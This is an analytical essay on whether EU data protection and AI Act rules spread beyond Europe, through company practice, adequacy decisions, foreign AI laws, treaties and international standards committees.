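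Dating sites' customers have more reason to worry about privacy than shops' customers do, but splitting isn't obviously harder for dating sites. Very large companies may have hoped to persuade American politicians that no new law was needed. Both explanations support G over D. The test covers only 70 sites, nearly all of them popular, so it can't show what very small companies did.

Companies can withdraw a protection more easily if they offer it voluntarily than if the law requires it. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019, the company made this right available only "in certain jurisdictions".

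### The same websites seen from ten countries

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) measured what websites do when someone visits, rather than what their privacy policies promise. In January 2025, the researchers used servers in ten countries to open the same 525 popular .com sites and watch each for a minute without clicking on anything. The servers were in Germany, Spain, Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and the United States (California). The researchers counted connections to trackers, the outside services that record visits for advertising, analytics or social media.

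On the 420 sites that loaded successfully everywhere, a visit from the EU (Germany or Spain) produced an average of 4.8 tracker connections, 50.5 percent fewer than the 9.7 from a visit in the same month from one of the other countries. This comparison can't prove that the law caused the difference, but a smaller test on 36 of the sites supports that explanation. Ignoring the consent banner instead of accepting it reduced tracker connections by 48.5 percent in Germany, where a company needs consent first, and by 21.1 percent in California, where it may track people until they object.

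The banners themselves spread further. Of the 420 sites, 119, or 28 percent, showed one in all ten countries, while 97 showed none anywhere and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues interpret the 28 percent as a moderate Brussels Effect, but conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people in Europe. The 28 percent may overstate European influence, since most of the ten countries have their own rules about notifying visitors, and a site can display a banner in Sydney while its trackers are already running. Showing a banner everywhere costs a company little, whereas reducing tracking costs it advertising revenue, so the condition D + G > R predicts that banners will spread further than limits on tracking.

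Similar laws outside the EU did not give people similar protection. Yu and colleagues classify Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa as countries that require consent before tracking but have done little to enforce it. Visits from all four produced more tracker connections than visits from Germany or Spain. About 73 percent of the common sites showed a banner in the two EU countries, compared with 37 to 46 percent in each of the other four. About 76 percent of South Korea's own popular sites connected to a tracker and fewer than 2 percent showed a banner, although South Korea also requires consent and has taken action against Meta.

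The paper attributes much of this pattern to enforcement. That is plausible, but the EU also has a larger and richer market than any of those countries, and ten countries are too few to separate the effect of enforcement from that of the market. India's law was also very new. The results do at least count against the idea that operators of global websites apply the strictest privacy law to all their users.

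### Protections that are harder to separate

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from twelve months before the GDPR took effect to six months after. The websites reduced their requests to outside technology services, such as those that supply advertising and analytics. Sites outside the EU with non-EU audiences did so too, even though the law did not apply to them. The reduction was greatest among less popular sites.

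This result conflicts less with Frankenreiter's than it first appears to. A lawyer can limit a right to deletion to Europeans by adding a sentence to a policy. An outside service is part of the website's code, so keeping it for Americans alone means maintaining two versions of the site. D is therefore higher for outside services, and a small site loses little by removing the service for everyone. Frankenreiter acknowledged that his method would miss such changes.

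Peukert and colleagues' evidence also has weaknesses. During their study, companies outside the EU often could not be sure whether regulators would consider them to be targeting Europeans, so some may have complied out of caution rather than to save the cost of a second version. The total number of outside services that sites used fell only once, then resumed its long rise. The use of tracking cookies from other companies did show a sustained decrease, but the study ended after six months. Yu and colleagues still measured a large gap in 2025, so any early spillover probably did not bring tracking elsewhere down to European levels.

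*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) also concludes that spillovers were limited. Its main analysis estimated that the law reduced tracking by 3.9 trackers. A second analysis compared only European users of European sites with American users of non-European sites, the two groups whose exposure to the law should differ most. If some sites abroad had followed the law, this comparison should have shown a larger effect, but the estimate was 2.9. This evidence is only indirect, and neither estimate would have revealed a spillover that reached American users of American sites, because it would have lowered tracking in the comparison group as well.

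Peukert and colleagues found that every major provider of web technology lost business after the GDPR took effect, but Google, the largest, lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. A regulation can therefore spread a dominant firm's practices, whether or not the regulator intended it.

### Which AI duties are likely to travel

In August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that companies would apply parts of it outside the EU. They considered this most likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems, which made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. Their examples included medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology. They expected less spread where markets are more regional, as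 in credit scoring and many government uses.

Their main reason was the cost of what they called "early forking". A developer that has to change something fundamental at the start of development may need to maintain two sets of technology from then on. They thought requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were particularly likely to spread. By the same reasoning, they expected little de facto spread from China's rules, because companies often already make separate products for the Chinese market and so have already paid much of the cost of differentiation.

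Siegmann and Anderljung also treated the GDPR as a precedent for de facto spread, but Frankenreiter's results weaken that part of their argument. The main part of their forecast remains untested because most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The original proposal did not classify foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that lawmakers might add duties for these models, and the final Act included them.

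The condition D + G > R helps sort the duties. Duties that shape a model during training are expensive to confine to Europe, but companies can geofence notices, rights and product features.

| Duty | Cost of limiting it to the EU | Extra cost of applying it elsewhere | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave certain material out of the training data | High, since it takes a second training run | A less useful model everywhere | Worldwide, unless the developer avoids the EU |
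| Test a model for severe risks | Limiting it saves nothing if the same model is on sale everywhere | Almost none, because the results already exist | Worldwide, for models on sale in the EU |
| Publish a summary of the training data | High, because anyone can read it online | Small, though critics and rivals abroad can use it | Worldwide |
| Label AI-generated images | Low | Low | Depends on what customers expect |
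| Refuse certain requests | Low if a filter does it, high if training does | Lost customers who want those outputs | Depends on the method |
| Let people object, or have a human review a decision | Low | Grows with the number of customers | Mostly the EU |

A requirement to test models for dangerous abilities spreads relatively well, because a developer that has tested a model for the European market doesn't have to test it again for customers in Brazil. But a developer can limit the law's effect abroad by keeping a model out of the EU, or by releasing it elsewhere first and finishing the European tests later. It can also respond to the test results by adding a safeguard only for European users.

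Companies can geofence even some of their training practices. When Meta began training its AI on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, it gave them a form to object but offered Americans no equivalent. The resulting model could be the same everywhere, although only Europeans had a say over their data.

Outputs are easier to vary by country. In January 2026, after widespread anger over sexualised images of real people made with the chatbot Grok, the social network X announced two restrictions. It stopped all users worldwide from getting Grok's account on X to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothes, but it blocked the generation of new images of that kind only in places where they were illegal.

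Other companies have delayed or withheld products. Apple released its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 but held them back from iPhones in the EU for about five months, citing European competition rules. Meta's licences for Llama 4 and for the image-reading models in Llama 3.2 excluded individuals and companies based in the EU, although European customers could still use products that others had built with the models. Because the models are open-weight, Meta could not easily stop someone in Europe from obtaining a copy. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (July 2026) reported further evidence of slower language model launches.

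These delays count against the cost-driven route in the short term, because people elsewhere use the product before the company has adapted it to European rules. The rules could still spread later, since a company that has built a version that meets EU law may find it cheaper to move everyone to it. Competition and privacy law caused most of these delays, so they are better evidence that companies can separate their markets than of how companies will respond to the AI Act.

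A UK case could show whether the same mechanism works for regulators outside the EU. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October 2026, ten leading AI companies promised to improve data protection after the UK's Information Commissioner's Office called for evidence. People in other countries will benefit if the companies change systems that all their users share, but not if they only add settings to British accounts.

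### Companies that cite the AI Act

The broadest evidence on the AI Act so far comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined disclosures by 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cited the Act, 47 percent were headquartered outside the EU. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the Foundation called this a Brussels Effect, though one that "is not yet broad-based".

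The 47 percent is a share of only those companies that had a formal AI governance framework, which were 13 percent of the total. Of the companies with a framework, 53 percent referred to the Act.

| Group | Calculation | Approximate number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the sample | | 2,973 |
| Those with a formal AI governance framework | 13% of 2,973 | 386 |
| Those whose framework refers to the AI Act | 53% of 386 | 205 |
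| Those with headquarters outside the EU | 47% of 205 | 96 |

About 96 non-EU companies, or 3 percent of the sample, therefore cited the Act. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true number could be between about 91 and 102. The UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, which announced the Foundation's main report on its data, written with UNESCO, gives the share of companies publicly committed to a governance framework as one in ten. With that share and the other two percentages unchanged, about 74 companies, or 2.5 percent, would have cited the Act. The two reports may define a framework differently, so this is only a rough check, but neither figure suggests that citing the Act is common.

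The 47 percent also doesn't measure how likely a non-EU company is to cite the Act, because that depends on how many non-EU companies the sample contained. If 2,400 of the 2,973 companies were outside the EU (an invented figure), the 96 that cited the Act would be 4 percent of them, while the 109 EU companies that cited it would be 19 percent of the EU total. The 47 percent would then be consistent with the Act having much more influence inside the EU than outside it.

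Many of the non-EU companies may also be citing a law that binds them. The Act can bind a company wherever it has its headquarters, although Hajdari's article opens by claiming that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow it. American companies made up 35 percent of the non-EU group, or about 34 companies, and over half of those were in information technology. Hajdari attributes much of the North American interest to technology and healthcare companies with a significant presence in the EU market. A company that prepares to obey European law in Europe is only complying with it. A citation doesn't show de facto spread, which would mean that the company also gives a job applicant in Ohio the same protection as one in Lyon.

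A citation also doesn't show that the company protects anyone in Lyon. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains that the data come from public disclosures and companies' survey answers. Companies that cited the Act tended to have a clear AI strategy and board oversight, and non-EU companies did better than EU ones on these measures. This may be because the foreign companies that cite the Act are large and well organised. Practices that affect individual people were much rarer. Only 12.4 percent of all companies had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to apply it. According to Thomson Reuters, 72 percent of the companies in the main report carried out no AI impact assessments.

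*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, uses the Foundation's figures to argue that the Act may become a global default. It argues that separate systems of AI governance could be too complex and risky for companies to run, and that fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover give companies a strong reason to obey. The fines encourage compliance in Europe, but they have little bearing on whether a company offers one version or two, because a company that splits its service correctly owes no fines for what it does elsewhere. The argument about complexity is more relevant, though the article doesn't estimate the cost. It also acknowledges that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services.

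A legal deadline may achieve little by itself, as the duty to publish a summary of training data shows. After the duty took effect, but before the Commission could impose fines, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that some large developers had published only a paragraph or two about their data, far less than the law requires. The law could not bring people outside Europe the full summaries because these developers had not published them in Europe either.

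The Commission can now enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and by late November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the companies respond by changing how they train or test their models, those changes will probably reach customers everywhere, since a separate European model would be expensive. But they could easily limit a new setting or notice to Europe.

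## How a law spreads through other legislatures

A foreign rule spreads de jure when other legislatures write it into their own law. It then also binds companies that sell nothing in Europe. A company that voluntarily offers Brazilians a European protection can withdraw it later, as Airbnb did with its American users' right to erasure, but it cannot do so once Brazilian law requires the protection. This kind of spread depends more on politicians' decisions than on companies' costs, so a right that companies can easily limit to users in Europe may still reach people elsewhere.

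### Five routes

The quickest way for a law to spread is imitation, which *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (McNicholas and Crum, 2024) defines as copying another jurisdiction's legislation without waiting to observe the outcomes. A ministry short of lawyers and time can produce a draft this way in weeks, and can tell its parliament that 27 countries already use the text. However, it also adopts provisions written for different courts and a different constitution.

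Learning is slower because legislators look at what a foreign law cost and whether it protected anyone before designing their own. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so a country that copied them by 2026 can't have learned from their results, but it could have learned from Europe's difficulties in preparing to apply them. South Korea gave companies a grace period under its AI law partly because the EU had fallen behind its own timetable, according to Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

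A government can also offer another country something in return for changing its law. The EU does this with personal data and has had some success, but the approach has also failed in some cases.

Treaties are a fourth route. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, and it is incorporating the AI Act into its own law, according to the think tank CEPA. Countries that hope to join the EU must adopt its legislation, and Albania's privacy law of December 2024 states that it is aligned with the GDPR, according to CEPA's map of such laws. The EU's influence is clear in these cases, but few countries are in either position. Trade agreements can also limit what a legislature may copy. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally forbids its members to demand a program's source code as a condition of sale.

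The last route is lobbying by companies that already obey the strict rule, as Vogel described in the case of California's exhaust limits. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, points out that these companies may instead lobby against a law if they find it too cumbersome or can deal with it by selling a separate product. A company that follows the European rule only in Europe would face a new cost if Brazil adopted it. So lobbying should help a law spread mainly when companies already follow it in places where it isn't required. CEPA reports that industry pressure weakened some of the high-risk provisions in Brazil's debate on AI.

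### Adequacy decisions

The GDPR restricts the transfer of personal data out of the EU. The European Commission can lift most of that restriction for a country whose data protection it finds adequate, meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's. According to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, data can then flow to that country without any further safeguard. Companies in other countries can receive European data only under other arrangements, such as approved contract terms.

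South Korea had a strict privacy law from 2011 and applied for an EU adequacy decision in 2015. The obstacle was enforcement, not the text of its rules. Meyer explains in *South Korea's EU adequacy decision rests on new legislative proposals* that the country's independent privacy commission could not enforce the law, and the interior ministry, which could, was not independent. The two sides first tried a partial decision covering only online services. A bill to move the enforcement powers to the commission went to Korean legislators in November 2018, and the reform took effect in August 2020. Korea also accepted extra safeguards on transparency, sensitive data and data transfers to third countries, which GRC World Forums describes as binding and enforceable in court. The PIPC's *Korea-EU Joint Press Statement on adopting the preliminary adequacy decision* announced the end of the talks in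 March 2021 and mentioned the commission's stronger powers. The decision followed in December 2021.

The Commission named a specific defect, the talks stalled over it, Korea corrected it, and the talks succeeded. This sequence is better evidence of EU influence than any similarity between two texts. The reform also changed who could enforce the law, and that change applied to everyone in Korea.

Japan met the condition more narrowly. It adopted supplementary rules that give a higher level of protection to personal data received from the EU, according to ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*. Those rules don't cover the data a Japanese shop collects from a Japanese customer. Governments can thus limit a protection by geography, much as companies do.

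The condition still has some force after the Commission grants a decision, because the Commission reviews its decisions and can withdraw them. Digital Watch's *European Commission maintains adequacy decisions for data flows to 11 countries* reports that the Commission examined eleven older decisions in January 2024 and found that the countries and territories they covered had modernised their laws, partly along the lines of the GDPR.

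The larger a country's digital exports to the EU, the more reason its government has to seek an adequacy decision. A study that ITIF cites found that countries with a decision increased their digital trade by up to 14 percent. As an invented example, suppose that adequacy would raise a country's digital exports to the EU by a tenth and that an independent regulator costs 10 million a year. A country that exports 5 billion would sell 500 million more, but one that exports 20 million would sell only 2 million more, which is less than the regulator costs. A government also needs a good chance of getting the decision from the Commission. Kenya, India and South Africa all adopted laws resembling the GDPR without receiving one, and ITIF notes that no country in sub-Saharan Africa has one. Their governments either overestimated their chances or had other reasons to copy the GDPR.

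In January 2026, the EU and Brazil recognised each other's data protection as adequate, after the EU's data protection board had noted how closely Brazil's framework followed the GDPR (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* (Duball) describes the decision as part of a broader trade partnership, so conditions and treaties can work together.

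### Counting privacy laws

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. An average of 3.3 countries a year adopted one over those 52 years, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. Greenleaf (2022) found in *Now 157 Countries* that most of the twelve laws passed between early 2021 and March 2022 drew substantially on the GDPR.

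The total number of countries with data privacy laws is a poor measure of the GDPR's effect. Greenleaf had already counted 120 in early 2017, more than a year before the GDPR applied. The count also depends on definitions. In early 2025, Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, counted 28 fewer than Greenleaf's 172. A later edition of the same directory lists 179 jurisdictions out of 240, according to Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. Few countries are left to pass a first law, so amendments now matter more than new laws, as Greenleaf concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025*.

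McNicholas and Crum measured how alike the texts are. One of their measures, the Jaccard distance, breaks each law into short fragments of text and compares the two sets, X and Y:

distance = 1 − (fragments in both X and Y) / (fragments in either)

If two laws contain 1,000 distinct fragments each and share 400, they contain 1,600 distinct fragments between them. The distance is 1 − 400/1,600, or 0.75. Identical texts score 0, and texts with no shared fragments score 1. To interpret these scores, McNicholas and Crum also scored pairs of laws whose relationship historians already know.

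| Pair of texts | Known relationship | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act 1956 and the UK's of 1948 | Copying | 0.541 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and the UK's of 2000 | Influence | 0.632 |
| Average pair of data protection laws | In question | 0.752 |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne | Influence | 0.768 |
| US and German tax rules on charities | None | 0.926 |

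The average pair of privacy laws is about as close as the first American copyright law was to its British model. About 14 percent of pairs fell below 0.69, the cut-off for calling two laws similar. On a second measure, cosine distance, only 1.4 percent met the equivalent cut-off, so the amount of copying found depends heavily on the measure used.

McNicholas and Crum conclude that imitation drove many of the new laws. The four most similar pairs of laws were on average 3.5 years apart, compared with at least 28 years for bills of rights with a shared legal origin. That leaves little time to see how a law works, write another and pass it. But a legislature could still have learned from experience with the EU's earlier directive of 1995.

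### Why similar laws do not prove EU influence

Two laws may resemble each other because both draw on a common source. The OECD published privacy guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its data protection treaty, Convention 108, in 1981. A country that followed either would have a law that partly resembles the EU's, even if its drafters had never read an EU directive. Similarly, Almada notes that the AI Act's definition of an AI system came from the OECD, so another country's use of that definition doesn't show that it copied the EU.

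Neighbours also copy one another. McNicholas and Crum found that regional grouping seemed more common than direct copying of the GDPR. Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados, for example, both allow companies to process personal data for the administration of justice or to exercise a function that the law gives someone. Zambia and Zimbabwe share a different list, which includes the public interest. The two Caribbean grounds also appear in the UK's Data Protection Act 1998, which put the EU's 1995 directive into British law. European ideas may well have reached the Caribbean through London, but this differs from a legislature choosing the GDPR because it admires the regulation or wants access to the EU's market.

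Laws with similar outlines can also impose different duties. *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World* (Sharma, Myers and colleagues, 2026) compares the privacy laws of the EU, California, India, China, South Africa and Brazil. All six can apply to organisations abroad that handle residents' data, a feature that many people associate with the EU. But California's law relies on a right to opt out instead of prior consent, and it covers data about households as well as individuals.

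The text of a law also doesn't show how much protection people get. In *A Regulatory Clustering of Privacy Laws*, Sonnenberg scored the written laws of several countries and found that Ghana's and Brazil's were closest to the GDPR but had the weakest enforcement provisions. China's scored highest for regulation and enforcement, but Sonnenberg judges that China protects personal data the least in practice because of broad exceptions for the state.

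To attribute a law to the EU, we would want it to be later than the European text and to contain a distinctive European provision that did not come from an earlier source common to both. We would also want evidence of what its drafters were reading or hoping to obtain. That evidence is unusually detailed for South Korea's privacy reform, but few AI laws have comparable evidence so far.

### AI laws outside the EU

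South Korea, Japan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam all passed national AI laws between December 2024 and December 2025. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill introduced in 2022, lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

| Law or bill | Risk tiers | Duties for general-purpose or very large models | Highest penalty | Main regulator |
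|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force August 2024, applies in stages) | Banned, high, limited, minimal | Yes, with more for models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations of training | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | AI Office and national authorities |
| South Korea (in force January 2026) | "High-impact" systems, no list of bans | Safety duties above 10²⁶ operations, if other criteria are met | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT |
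| Japan (in force 2025) | None | None | None for companies | Cabinet-level AI headquarters |
| Kazakhstan (in force January 2026) | High, medium, minimal, plus bans | No separate set | Small fines under the administrative code | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development |
| Vietnam (in force March 2026) | High, medium, low | No separate set | Left to government decree | Ministry of Science and Technology |
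| Brazil (Senate text of December 2024) | Banned, high | Yes, with more for systemic risk | 50 million reais per breach or 2% of turnover in Brazil | Data protection authority, with sector regulators |
| Canada (lapsed January 2025) | "High-impact" systems | Added in proposed amendments | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue | Minister, with a commissioner |

The idea of sorting systems by risk has spread furthest. The Brazilian and Canadian bills both include turnover-based fines, but the Canadian bill lapsed and the Brazilian bill still needed the lower house's approval after the Senate vote. Kazakhstan's bans on practices such as social scoring and manipulation come closest to direct borrowing among the four enacted laws.

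South Korea's law shows that laws with similar terms can impose quite different requirements. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes it as following the EU's Act and Colorado's in a turn towards risk-based regulation. The law requires notices to users, labels on AI-generated content, and risk management plans and human oversight for high-impact systems. Developers of the largest models must also identify, assess and reduce risks, so the developer in Seoul from the opening section may have a legal duty close to the testing norm. But the Korean compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists further criteria, such as the use of state-of-the-art technology. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside Korea's duties for the largest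 models.

Korea's highest fine is about a two-thousandth of the EU's fixed maximum, and Lee writes that only a few kinds of breach can lead to it. Her example is Grok's sexualised images of real people. The Act would require a label on such an image, and a missing label could lead to the small fine, although Korea's separate law on sexual deepfakes is harsher. The ministry is also postponing most investigations and fines until at least the end of 2026, except in cases of serious social harm. According to an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the ministry's documents describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The expected penalty F in the opening section's inequality is therefore close to zero. A Korean company that changes its practice this year is probably doing so for another reason, such as preparing for later enforcement.

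Companies also have trouble knowing what the Korean law requires of them. In December 2025, 98 percent of 101 Korean AI start-ups said in a survey that they were not ready to comply, Lee reports. Eleven months later, a lawyer at a large Seoul firm still complained that the law was unclear about who had which duties, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the government's AI strategy committee decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing statutes before writing new ones.

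Japan chose a different kind of law, the AI Promotion Act, which relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Other governments have no general AI law. CEPA lists the UK, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore among those taking a lighter approach. South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt rely on their rules for data protection, finance and cybersecurity, which do not settle who counts as a provider or which systems are high-risk under the EU's AI Act (Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*). Companies in these four countries may still have to answer those questions, because European customers can write the Act's requirements into contracts.

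### Should other countries copy the AI Act?

Marco Almada and Anca Radu worried in 2024 that the Act would spread and cause harm as it did. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises their argument that the Act promises to protect fundamental rights but relies on product safety law, which is more limited. Product safety law suits a toaster, whose maker can estimate how often it will catch fire, better than it suits discrimination or surveillance, where many small intrusions can add up to a serious loss of freedom without any single one looking dangerous. The EU chose this approach because its powers to legislate on rights are limited and its powers over the single market are broad. Most national parliaments have no such limit, so if they copied the Act, they would inherit a weakness they could have avoided.

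This argument holds only if countries copy the Act closely and treat it as enough. The enacted laws in the table show little sign of close copying. A country could also go beyond the Act by adding a right to challenge automated decisions, and Almada notes that Brazil's bill tries to strengthen the European model's protection of rights. The concern is more serious for a government with few experts, which may take a certificate of conformity with a European standard as proof that a system respects people's rights.

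Almada's more recent work puts more weight on the obstacles to copying. *The EU AI Act in a global perspective* (Almada, 2026) argues that the Act's peculiar design and the geopolitics of AI make it an unlikely "gold standard", and that copying it may be neither necessary nor sufficient to address most countries' own concerns. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and a separate regime for general-purpose models in 113 articles and thirteen annexes. A country without the EU's standards bodies, testing organisations and market surveillance authorities would be copying references to institutions it doesn't have. The table is consistent with this argument, since the enacted laws keep the Act's tiers but drop most of its institutional arrangements.

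Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, doubts that the EU should expect to set the standard. He draws on experimentalist governance, a theory in which independent jurisdictions try different solutions to a shared problem under uncertainty, watch one another's results and borrow selectively. He thinks the Act suits this process because it is largely procedural. It requires companies to assess and document risks, and leaves much of the substance to later standards and codes. It also combines two competing strategies, regulating uses through national authorities and regulating models through the AI Office, and either may prove better in practice. He expects other countries to copy the Act's outright prohibitions more readily than its procedures, which fits Kazakhstan's law.

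Mutual learning describes Korea's reaction to the EU's timetable well, but it requires governments to observe results and adjust, and up to 2026 there were few results. Countries that pass different laws within a year of each other may just as easily be ignoring one another's experience as learning from it. Crum's account would gain support if governments revised their laws after seeing how the Commission's enforcement against general-purpose models turns out.

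ITIF, whose Center for Data Innovation campaigns for light regulation of data and AI, calls the Brussels Effect "regulatory imperialism" and urges poorer countries to build flexible regional rules rather than adopt EU-style AI and data rules wholesale. It argues that the EU writes rules for rich countries with experienced regulators, and that in other countries the same rules take up scarce staff and favour large Western companies that can afford to comply. It says Kenya borrowed heavily from the GDPR even though the African Union already had a convention on data protection.

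The point about scarce regulators is sound, because copied privacy laws are often weakly enforced. The estimate of economic harm is less convincing. ITIF cites a study that estimated that tighter restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1 percent between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR applied only from May 2018. The study also concerned restrictions on moving data, and a country can copy the GDPR's rights without requiring companies to store data at home. ITIF's own figure of up to 14 percent more digital trade suggests that adopting European rules can benefit a country economically when the EU grants it adequacy in return. ITIF also complained that Brazil had copied the GDPR without receiving an adequacy decision, but Brazil received one in January 2026. ITIF's stronger complaint is that most of the poorer countries that adopted such laws have borne the costs and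 not yet received the benefit.

### The Council of Europe convention

European rules can also spread through a treaty that other countries join. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* treats this as a separate, indirect kind of Brussels Effect. The precedent is Convention 108, a privacy treaty. By 2021, eight countries outside the Council of Europe had joined it, including Argentina, Mexico, Morocco and Senegal, according to *The European model* by the French data protection authority CNIL. Part of the reason, according to Eduardo Bertoni, a former head of Argentina's data authority, is that some of them saw membership as a way to strengthen their case for an EU adequacy decision.

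The Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The EU, the UK and the United States were among the first to sign. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. The EU negotiated for a text compatible with its own AI Act, but the convention contains no thresholds for testing models and no fines. Each country may decide whether to apply the obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies in other ways.

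Joining the convention could therefore bring a country close to European principles without imposing any of the AI Act's specific duties. CEPA reports that Switzerland plans to implement the convention through targeted changes to existing laws instead of copying the Act. The treaty gives Swiss legislators an alternative to the EU's law, but Swiss companies that sell in the EU must still obey the Act there.

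### American pressure

The United States has used trade policy to discourage other countries from adopting digital rules like the EU's. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against governments whose digital taxes or regulations burden American companies. That June, Canada cancelled its digital services tax after he broke off trade talks over it. In July, his administration opened a trade investigation into Brazil, partly over digital trade. In August, the State Department told its diplomats in Europe to lobby against the EU's law on online platforms. In November, South Korea promised that its rules on digital services, including platform regulation, would not discriminate against American companies.

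The United States has also borrowed the adequacy finding, which the EU uses to get other countries to raise their data protection standards. In a July 2025 trade framework, Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as providing adequate protection for personal data under Indonesian law. The United States secured this commitment by offering lower tariffs, although it has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

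Most of this pressure concerned taxes, platforms and data, so it is better evidence of what Washington could do to AI laws than of what it has done. It also came too late to explain some outcomes. South Korea passed its AI law in December 2024 and Canada's bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, both before Trump took office, and Japan had preferred voluntary guidance for years. The US International Trade Administration simply advises companies to prepare for Korea's law, which it calls flexible and distinct from the "more prescriptive EU model". Pressure is more likely to affect countries that had not yet decided, such as Brazil, and the EU itself. Crum reports that American objections and complaints from European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing the Act's implementation in 2025.

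### Is AI law following the GDPR's path?

Four countries outside the EU passed national AI laws in about a year, so by number of laws alone, AI legislation has started slightly faster than the long-run average for privacy. The GDPR is also a demanding comparison, because it followed 45 years of national laws, two international instruments and an earlier directive. The AI Act had much less to build on in its own field, chiefly the OECD's 2019 AI principles, so two years is too short a time to conclude that other countries will never follow it closely.

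Other countries have adopted the AI Act's language of risk but few of its costly duties and none of its large penalties, whereas many privacy laws reproduced the European list of rights and legal grounds. This is partly because the AI Act offers foreign governments no reward comparable to an adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU to their country. A Korean company that sells a high-risk system in the EU must meet the Act's requirements however strict Korean law is. The Act does let testing bodies in other countries certify products if the EU has signed an agreement with that country, but this is a much smaller benefit.

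Without such a reward, a government that copies the Act must want its protections or expect to save on drafting. In either case, it has reason to copy the parts that are easiest to implement. The EU could change this by recognising other countries' tests of AI models, so that a developer assessed in Seoul would not have to repeat the tests for Brussels. The EU would then have a reason to ask, as it did in the privacy talks, whether Korea's regulator had the independence and powers to check what developers do.

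## How standards committees shape AI rules

A government that doesn't want to copy the AI Act can refer to an international standard instead. Many international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that first met in 2018. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counted 44 published SC 42 standards and another 48 in development in July 2026. The published standards cover subjects such as vocabulary, data quality, bias and the robustness of neural networks. A series on testing AI was still in development, although leading developers had been testing their models for years.

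### From proposal to published standard

SC 42's members are countries, each represented by one national standards body. A company that wants to take part has to go through one of these bodies. The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rulebook, set out the procedure.

A new standard starts with a proposal, usually from a national body, though the committee's secretariat, another committee or a partner organisation can also make one. The proposal needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, not counting abstentions. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of those countries must also agree to supply experts. If 24 of 30 countries vote for a proposal but only four offer experts, the project doesn't start.

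The experts then write the text in a working group. National bodies nominate them, but they are supposed to speak for themselves rather than for a country or an employer. The convenor looks for consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any significant part of the interests concerned. Several companies acting together can often block a clause, though one alone may not be able to.

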